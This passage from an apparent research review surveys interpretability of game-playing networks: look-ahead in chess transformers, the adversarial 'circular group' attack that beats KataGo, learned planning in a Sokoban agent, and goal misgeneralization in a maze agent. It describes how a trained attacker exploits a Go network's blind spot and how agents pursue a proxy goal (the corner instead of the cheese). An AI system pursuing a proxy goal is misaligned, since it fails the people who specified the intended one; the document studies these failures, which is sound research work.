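The Leela results locate parts of a computation in particular layers. Litman's September 2026 study, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, shows that such locations can depend on an input. It examines Maia-3, a network with eight layers and 23 million parameters that imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input. The rating k enters as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak and one for strong play:

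e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

Raising k from 700 to 2500 lowers the weak vector's share from 0.86 to 0.5 without changing any of the network's weights.

Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The centre of mass is the average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by those changes. For example, if removing a head in layer 2 changes the logit by 2, removing one in layer 5 changes it by 1, and no other head matters, the centre is (2 × 2 + 5 × 1)/3 = 3. Litman measured how the centre shifted for forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, in positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks of the king and queen, and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops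 and rooks.

The early computation remains even as later layers contribute more. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, grow four- to eightfold and account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500. One of these later heads mostly connects squares a knight's move apart, much like Leela's knight heads.

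The puzzle results don't support reading this shift as a sign that stronger play involves more look-ahead, although Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they improve. They suggest that depth in the network is a poor measure of how many moves ahead it looks. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in the same position, the centre moved by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, where Leela's look-ahead effects are strongest, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero. Even blunders shifted deeper into the network as the rating rose, while the network grew less likely to play them.

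This is a reason to check a circuit under more than one condition before treating it as fixed. It doesn't show that Leela's heads would change roles, because Maia-3 is a different network with a different training objective.

### Look-ahead or search

Most of the evidence so far follows one line of play, but search requires comparing several. Cruz looked for a second line in 609 puzzles with two good continuations, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Damaging the activations at the target of B's first move made A more likely, as expected, because the probabilities must add up to one, but damaging the target of B's third move often did so too. L12H12 also appeared to pass information from the third move to the first separately within each line. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed Leela's layers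 into sparse pathways and also reported parallel reasoning.

So Leela probably represents more than one continuation in some positions, and information about a later move can shift its choice between them. This goes beyond look-ahead along a single line, but it doesn't establish search, because no experiment has found a separate evaluation for each line. Disrupting Leela's representation of B's third move might lower an estimate of how good B is, or it might break a pattern that supports B's first move, and either would make Leela more likely to choose A.

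The evidence supports the view that Leela looks ahead in hard tactical positions, most clearly after sacrifices, but it does not prove that Leela searches. Leela has only 15 layers in which to compare lines of play, whereas the recurrent networks that play Sokoban can revisit a plan over many steps, so their revisions are easier to observe.

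## What Go networks compute and why they misjudge circular groups

All stones in Go are alike, and a stone's strength depends on the stones it is connected to, sometimes across the whole board. A Go network therefore has to work out facts about whole groups of stones. The rules determine these facts, so researchers can check the network's answers. Even KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gets them badly wrong in one kind of position.

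### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can play there only if the move makes a capture. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because filling one eye would always leave the other as a liberty. Players call safe groups alive and doomed ones dead. A player may pass instead of moving. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

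A ladder is a forced chase. A group with one liberty extends and gains a second, the attacker takes one away, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge, but usually escapes if the chase runs into a stone of the group's colour, called a ladder breaker.

KataGo receives much of this as input. Hand-written code marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, moves that would capture in a ladder, and areas that are unconditionally safe. Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, receives only the stones on the board over the last eight turns and the side to move. (It is a different program from Leela Chess Zero.) Leela Zero's network has to compute liberties and ladders itself, so it is the better place to look for these computations.

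### Terms from human commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used written game reviews as labels for probes. They collected 458,182 comments on 9,524 games and recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained. They then trained linear probes to predict the terms from each layer of two policy networks, one that imitates human players and another, ELF OpenGo, that learned by self-play.

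Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains a given term above one whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe for "pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. The probe for "atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 in the imitation network and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo, and the probe for "eye" scored 0.67 and 0.73, respectively. The probes did significantly better on Go terms than on control words, and better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy.

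The comment terms were easiest to read from later layers, and patterns that a simple program can find on the board, such as walls and cuts, from early ones. The average scores for these patterns were 0.96 and 0.98. Tomlin and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers hold abstractions similar to those in the commentary. The labels are noisy, though, because reviewers often don't mention an obvious atari. Some scores may also reflect the stage of the game more than the concept. For example, "fuseki", which means the opening, scored about 0.85, but a probe could predict that term fairly well by estimating how many stones are on the board. One control word, "opponents", scored higher than "atari" in both networks. The study did not test whether either network uses this information.

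### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Patching experiments on Leela Zero come closer to a mechanism. The network has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels. The test set contained 50 pairs of boards, each with a ladder that Black could continue, and one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. Averaging the log probabilities, the policy head gave the ladder move 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The researchers copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it and measured

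effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_without) / (ℓ_with − ℓ_without)

where ℓ is the log probability of the ladder move. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. That is enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The runner-up among the channels had an effect of 15.7%.

The judgement forms about as early as the architecture allows. Each block has two 3×3 filters, so information travels at most two points per block. In one example, a breaker was too far away to affect the ladder move before the fourth block.

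Channel 118 seems to mark a stone in the path that a ladder would take, while other parts of the network establish whether there is a ladder. When the researchers moved one stone so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly changed, so it does not detect ladders itself. The channel covers only one of the four diagonal directions. Preliminary work found similar early channels for the other three, so the network apparently learned the same thing four times. It is less clear how the channel gets its signal, because a set of 154 block-and-channel combinations that feed into it recovered only about 40% of its effect.

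### Storing facts about the whole board

Leela Zero must also represent quantities that aren't tied to a single point on the board, such as how good it would be to pass. Its policy head reads this mainly from the top row of one feature map, and the network makes room by shifting that map's move preferences down by one row. The head also reads some activity from the third row from the bottom of a second, unshifted map, which suggests that good moves on that row should make passing more likely. The researchers tested this by building such a position in four orientations, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The pass probability was two to three times as high in the predicted orientation as in the others.

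Leela Zero's value head reduces all 256 channels to one map of the board and weights the points on that map in a checkerboard pattern. Activity on one set of points raises the value estimate, and activity on a second set, offset by one column, lowers it. Checkerboards in image networks usually come from layers that skip or pool positions, but Leela Zero has neither kind of layer, and nobody has explained the pattern.

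Territory is easier to recognise. Before creating KataGo, David Wu displayed the channels of a small network trained only to predict human moves. Some looked like maps of the areas each player would control, although the training data included no results or scores. KataGo learns such a map directly, because one of its outputs predicts the owner of every point. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses these predictions to measure how strongly groups and contested areas affect one another, but does not use KataGo's activations.

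So do Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, who express KataGo's value output as a sum of interactions between stones. They choose ten stones, evaluate all 1,024 boards that result from removing some of them, and compute for each set of stones S

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the log odds of a win for White when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. Suppose v is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.2 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0, so the pair is worth 1.0 more than its stones are separately. The method adds a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any stone in the set is present, and chooses the mixture of the two types that leaves the smallest total.

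More than 90% of the interactions were small, leaving roughly 100 to 250 larger ones per position. This sparsity is partly a product of the method, because the fitting procedure favours small interactions, and the full set of interactions reproduces the outputs by construction. Professional players could make sense of some recurring combinations of stones but not others. Many of the 1,024 boards would also never arise in a real game.

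### How a circular group loses the game

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo and could query the network but not see its weights. Training took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. In a typical game, with the attacker playing White, the trap develops like this:

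1. White opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances exceeds 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small block of stones that is dead by normal standards.
3. Black's stones surround the block and link up behind it, forming a ring with the white stones inside.
4. From move 74, White gradually encloses the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. The ring now lies between two sets of white stones.
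5. Black can still save the ring with a simple move that someone a few months into the game might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable.

KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game in such cases and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and a novice on the research team beat it. The team's Go expert learned the attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

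The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions (visits) per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. More search helps, but the search relies on the same mistaken value estimates until it gets close to the capture. In the attacker's wins at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five decisive positions from games played at a million visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

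### The double-counting hypothesis

Wu has proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A 3×3 filter passes information only between neighbouring points, so the easiest way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If the neighbour to the east reports three liberties and a stone has one of its own, it reports four to the west. In symbols, the message from stone j to its neighbour i is

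m(j→i) = ℓ(j) + Σ m(k→j), summed over j's other neighbours k in the group

where ℓ(j) is the number of liberties next to j. (This ignores liberties that two stones share.) Adding up the messages that reach a stone gives the right total if the group branches like a tree, because every message starts at a dead end.

A ring has no dead ends, so totals passed from stone to stone keep circulating and the same liberties are counted repeatedly. In a ring of 20 stones with four liberties, a stone with none of its own receives totals of four from both directions within 20 steps, which makes its count eight. After 40 steps it is 16. To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn and almost never matters.

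In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, applies the same reasoning to eyes. A network might then count a ring's one eye as two, which would make the ring look permanently safe. This explanation seems more plausible for KataGo, whose input already marks any group with three liberties or fewer, so miscounted liberties alone would not easily explain why its confidence lasts until just before the capture.

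The evidence for this account varies from part to part. Behavioural tests show that the closed loop triggers the error. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones opened the ring but left the liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In Wu's tests, the error also disappeared when the surrounding group did not link back to itself, even though the inner stones were still surrounded.

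The evidence from activations is weaker. In the same pairs of positions, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, while earlier layers did not change in this way. Those channels also differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions. They did not change when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, which is a useful control. But the two networks begin to diverge at around layers 16 to 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error. Wang and colleagues compared these activations without patching them. Copying the activations from the open ring into the closed one would show whether they affect the value estimate.

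Wu is more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too few examples, but calls the double counting a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". There appears to be no published circuit-level account of how KataGo, or any other strong Go network, decides whether a group is alive.

### Rare positions, architecture and self-play

Wu estimates that large rings that are not otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If rarity is the problem, extra examples should help, and they do, though only partly. In December 2022, KataGo began training with 0.08% of its self-play games starting from ring positions. According to *Early adversarial training*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game.

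In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained new attackers against later KataGo networks and against two defences they developed themselves. All the attackers in the table win by capturing a ring. They had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

| Network attacked | Training against rings | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
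|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Selected positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Selected positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Selected positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained in nine rounds | Games against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | None | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the researchers then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker won with a ring of a different size, in a different place, or with different stones inside. These variations make little difference to a human defender. The networks therefore seem to learn how to handle particular rings without learning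 what the rings have in common. This is what one would expect if training adds exceptions to a faulty rule, though win rates alone cannot confirm that the rule is still there.

Another possible cause is the small 3×3 filter. Larger filters (kernels) would carry information farther in each layer, but Tseng and colleagues did not include them among their defences. On Wu's account, they might not help much, because information that travels faster can still go round the ring twice.

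The vision transformer is a more drastic test, because attention can connect distant parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers entirely on its own self-play games. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that at 32,768 visits the network plays about as well as the strongest professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players. It still lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer. It misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

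Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. Their result shows that a network can have this weakness without 3×3 filters, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could also learn to add up the totals from neighbouring points. That method would fail on a ring in the same way. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

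Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation. A network that plays itself faces an opponent that misjudges the same positions, so neither side has an incentive to exploit the error. Wu found that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, three independently trained networks of the AlphaZero type, also misjudge circular groups. But the effect of self-play is hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because self-play makes these positions rare in the training data.

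### The gift blind spot

One of the new attackers found a weakness unrelated to circular groups and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

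KataGo's input marks moves that superko currently forbids, but when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. The input also specifies which version of the superko rule applies, yet the network's predictions for these positions are the same under every version. The shape is harmless in most games, so the network has probably learned a rule that lacks a rare exception, much as Wu suspects for rings. But the gift mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can find it more easily, and the attack becomes ineffective at high visit counts where the ring attacks still work.

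## How a Sokoban agent forms and revises a plan

Tree search can correct some of KataGo's mistakes, but the best-studied Sokoban agents have no tree search, so any planning they do must happen inside the network. In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. If a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target, the player can't get behind it to push it out, and the level is lost. A box can also seal off a corridor the player still needs to enter. The harm may not be apparent until many moves later, so it helps to work out a route before the first push.

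Most of the studies use computer-generated levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. The agent gets a reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

### A network that runs three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They call the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later studies examine has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and every layer keeps a memory laid out like the board. Before each move, the network runs the whole stack of layers three times, in three "ticks":

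sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here iₜ is the encoded image of the board, s is the combined memory of the three layers, and f is one pass through the stack. The network performs nine layer updates per move. The last layer's output also feeds into the first layer at the next tick. Training is model-free, and no part of the design requires the network to build or compare plans.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large residual network without memory solved 96%, and an agent with an explicit model of the environment solved 84%.

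Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether the network could use the extra ticks on the same image. The share of medium-difficulty levels solved rose by about 5%, while a recurrent network without convolutional layers did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that six extra thinking steps improved its performance by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. This suggests that waiting helps by preventing greedy pushes before the network has worked out what they would block.

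### Pacing to gain time

The agent often delays without being forced to. It walks in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps.

They tested whether the agent loops to gain computing time. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another experiment, they made the agent stand still just as it was about to start a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for at least 30 steps.

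The researchers also retrained the agent with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent waited, but the total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant. Together, these results are good evidence that most loops give the network time to compute, though some are probably accidental.

### Reading the plan square by square

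The fact that an agent plays better with more time does not show what its network computes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

They looked for plans in the form of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the episode had finished.

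For each layer, they trained linear probes on the 32 activations at a single square, so each probe had only 160 parameters. They scored each probe by macro F1, which averages five scores, one for each possible answer, based on the probe's false alarms and misses. Accuracy would be misleading because "never" is correct for most squares. If it were correct for 85% of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 85% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.18.

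In all three layers, probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly changed the results for the activation probes. The network therefore stores information about a square's future mainly at that square.

Taufeeque and colleagues' probes of their separately trained agent achieved F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions on hard levels. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

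### Plans that grow and change

The probe's predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked these arrows from tick to tick and found that routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' scores improved over the 15 extra ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

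The agent also revised some of its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have shut the agent out of another part of the level. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan to push one of them elsewhere. Bush and colleagues also changed the level during play. In all five of their published examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent changed its plan to go around the wall. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the plan changed in three examples but not in the other two.

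These are selected examples from hand-made levels. A more systematic test used levels in which an obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end, with 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

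Plan quality also helps to explain pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the box probe's F1 score was 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at matching times without a loop. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at other times. Some of that difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve.

### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the plan by editing the plan and letting the agent continue playing. They built levels with a short and a long route for either the agent or a box. They then added the probe's vector for the desired answer to the activations at each square they chose to edit.

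They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar size. The table gives average success rates on 200 levels of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
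|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked, though their success varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors did better in every test. In the published examples, the researchers specified only the first direction of the long route, yet the decoded plan changed to follow that route, so the network seems to have planned the rest itself.

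Ordinary levels are a harder test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves on hard levels by editing one square, and edits made with the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases. They often failed when the new push would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The edited square also conflicted with the rest of the stored plan, and the agent usually returned to a better route once the editing stopped.

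### Path channels and the kernels between them

A probe combines many channels, so it can recover a plan without showing how the network builds it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the individual channels and the weights that connect them. They classed 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels. Of these, 20 show future box pushes, 10 show the agent's future moves, and 29 combine several directions. A high activation in a "box right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right.

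Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover ten to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, when the network copies it into the short-term channel.

The researchers tested the importance of these channels by removing the information the channels had carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

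The plan grows through the network's 3×3 filters, or kernels. Some kernels extend a route by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones add a turn. A simplified update for the "right" activation r at one square, leaving out the network's gates, is

r′ = r + a·r(next square to the right) + b·r(next square to the left) + c·d(square above) − k·d + s

Here d is the "down" activation, and a, b, c and k are positive weights. The a term extends a route backwards, the b term extends it forwards, and the c term turns a downward route to the right. The k term makes "right" and "down" compete at the same square. The signal s comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets but negative at walls.

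### A small level in four rounds

Consider a small part of a level with free floor above row A and to the left of column 1, and wall below row C:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | box | floor | wall | wall |
| **B** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **C** | floor | floor | floor | target |

Pushing the box right to A2 would ruin the level, because the agent could not get to its right side or below it to push it out. If activations spread by one square per round, the plan develops roughly as follows:

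1. "Right" and "down" become active at the box, A1. "Right" also becomes active at C3, because a push from there would put the box on the target.
2. From the box, "right" spreads to A2 and "down" to B1. From the target, "right" spreads back to C2. The wall makes "right" negative at A3.
3. "Right" spreads back to C1. This completes a route: down from A1 and B1, then right from C1, C2 and C3. Meanwhile, the negative value spreads from A3 back to A2.
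4. The negative value reaches the box and weakens "right" there. "Down" wins.

To illustrate the last round with invented numbers, suppose "right" and "down" are both 1.0 at A1, "right" is −1.2 at A2, "down" is 1.0 at B1, and a and k are both 0.5. The new value of "right" at A1 is 1.0 + 0.5 × (−1.2) − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.1. The new value of "down" is 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0. The same weights that extended the route have passed the negative value at A2 back to A1.

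### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this suppression in a larger level, where a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. They made the negative activations near the wall positive, and the plan went through the wall. When they repeated the edit on suitable cases from 512 levels, it stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as the competition between directions.

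The researchers tested this competition between routes in a level with two equally good ones. Normally, the route with slightly stronger activation suppresses the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used this account to fix a failure. The agent solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones because activations faded as the route grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the layers' memory by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. (They also had to replace the output layers, which accept only one board size.) With a factor of 1.4, the activations became chaotic on a very large level and the plan got stuck in a loop.

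### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and the labels for the others are approximate. For example, a linear formula based on the board and the agent's future moves predicts the box channels' activations with an average correlation of 0.66. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because the formula ignores rejected plans and gradual changes. The extension pattern is also clearer in the average kernel than in individual kernels, most of which do not match the ideal form.

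Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers do not know what triggers the switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change the chosen route for no apparent reason. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10–15 squares away instead of spreading in every direction, and nobody has found the source of this bias.

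### From a value function to a planning-like algorithm

The researchers' description of the agent has changed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

The 2025 paper's full title includes "finding a transition model and value function". A transition model specifies how actions change the state. The paper likens the path activations to a value function because their strength determines which route the agent keeps.

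In the published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the overall process as a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The abstract no longer mentions a value function. This narrower wording fits the evidence better because the kernels encode how a push changes one box's position, but the network has no unified representation of the whole board after the push, which an explicit environment model might have.

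An experiment in the 2025 paper shows a problem with the term "value". The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network selected the longer route, although every step reduces the reward. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network selected the shorter one. The activations therefore seem to favour the route that reaches the target first and most strongly, not the one with the higher expected return. In normal play, the favoured route is usually the shorter one, because routes grow one square at a time.

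### Which parts of search the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for generation. Probes show routes growing from both ends, the kernels account for this growth, and two routes for the same box can be active at once. The experiment that removed the competition between directions gives causal evidence for selection, though in a constructed level. The evidence for backtracking is a worked case and a test across hundreds of levels, which was much more successful for long-term plans.

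The evidence is weakest for evaluation. The network distinguishes routes that run into walls from routes that connect, and changing its activations changes which route it chooses. This could count as evaluating whether a route is feasible, but no experiment has found an estimate of how good each complete solution would be. The agent therefore appears to perform a limited search over routes for individual boxes, which is more than anyone has shown for Leela. Its changes of target suggest that it also resolves conflicts between boxes, though the mechanism is less clear.

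### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more agents with different random seeds. Using an automatic labelling method, they found between 28 and 36 plan channels in each agent, including short-term and long-term ones. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the original agent, this competition emerged after about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

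The evidence from other designs is preliminary. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a residual network, and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a residual network represents a plan that affects its moves. A residual network has no memory, so it must form its plan again at every step. In the later comparison by Taufeeque and colleagues, the residual network solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and the recurrent one solved 76.6%, both without extra time. Neither group has traced a planning algorithm through the residual network's weights.

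Bush and colleagues also studied a recurrent agent that plays Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but they used only probes. They leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in environments unlike Sokoban. Sokoban is unusually well suited to building plans from both ends because boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

### A test case for detecting search

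A method for detecting learned search needs to be tested on a network whose workings are at least partly known. The Sokoban agent is a good candidate because it has only about 1.3 million parameters and its weights are public. In slides for a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest it as a test case for automated interpretability. They call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, but say they have identified only "sort of a value function".

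Du and Chung (2026) ran such a test in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent, but no web access, and asked the group whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the main results of the original study, which Chung also worked on, into 11 findings. The group recovered 75.8% of them on average over three runs. It did best at finding representations with probes and less well at explaining how plans form or at changing them. It missed that plans grow from both ends. Other automated systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings.

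The AI models may have seen the original paper in training, but simple recall is an unlikely explanation because the other systems used some of the same models and scored low. A stricter test would also include a network that does not search, to check whether the systems falsely report search. Sokoban agents saved during training, before the competition between directions emerges, might serve as comparisons if other experiments confirmed that they were not searching in some other way.

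## How a maze-solving agent represents its goal

The Sokoban agent's goal is clear because the only way to finish a level is to push the boxes onto the targets. A goal is harder to identify when two different goals would have earned the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the study in which CoinRun agents ran past the coin, also includes a simpler example, a mouse in a maze.

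### Cheese or corner

The agent steers a mouse from the bottom left of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. In the first version, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, so "reach the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to the same moves and earned the same reward. When Di Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, so its skill carried over to the new situation even though the intended goal did not.

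The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a square region in the corner. Agents trained with larger regions reached cheese elsewhere more often, but location still had some influence until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not always be enough. They define the regret of a policy π in a maze θ as the return it loses compared with the best possible policy:

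G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

If returns range from 0 to 1 and one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in that maze, or 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average return can therefore end with this agent. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximise regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, would keep placing the cheese away from the corner, because this agent's regret is large in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret also gets nearly the best return in any new mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than random sampling but sometimes still failed. These methods also need training mazes with the cheese away from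 the corner, and a correct reward in those mazes.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these agents in detail. The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and its input covers the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. In a few mazes it settles somewhere else.

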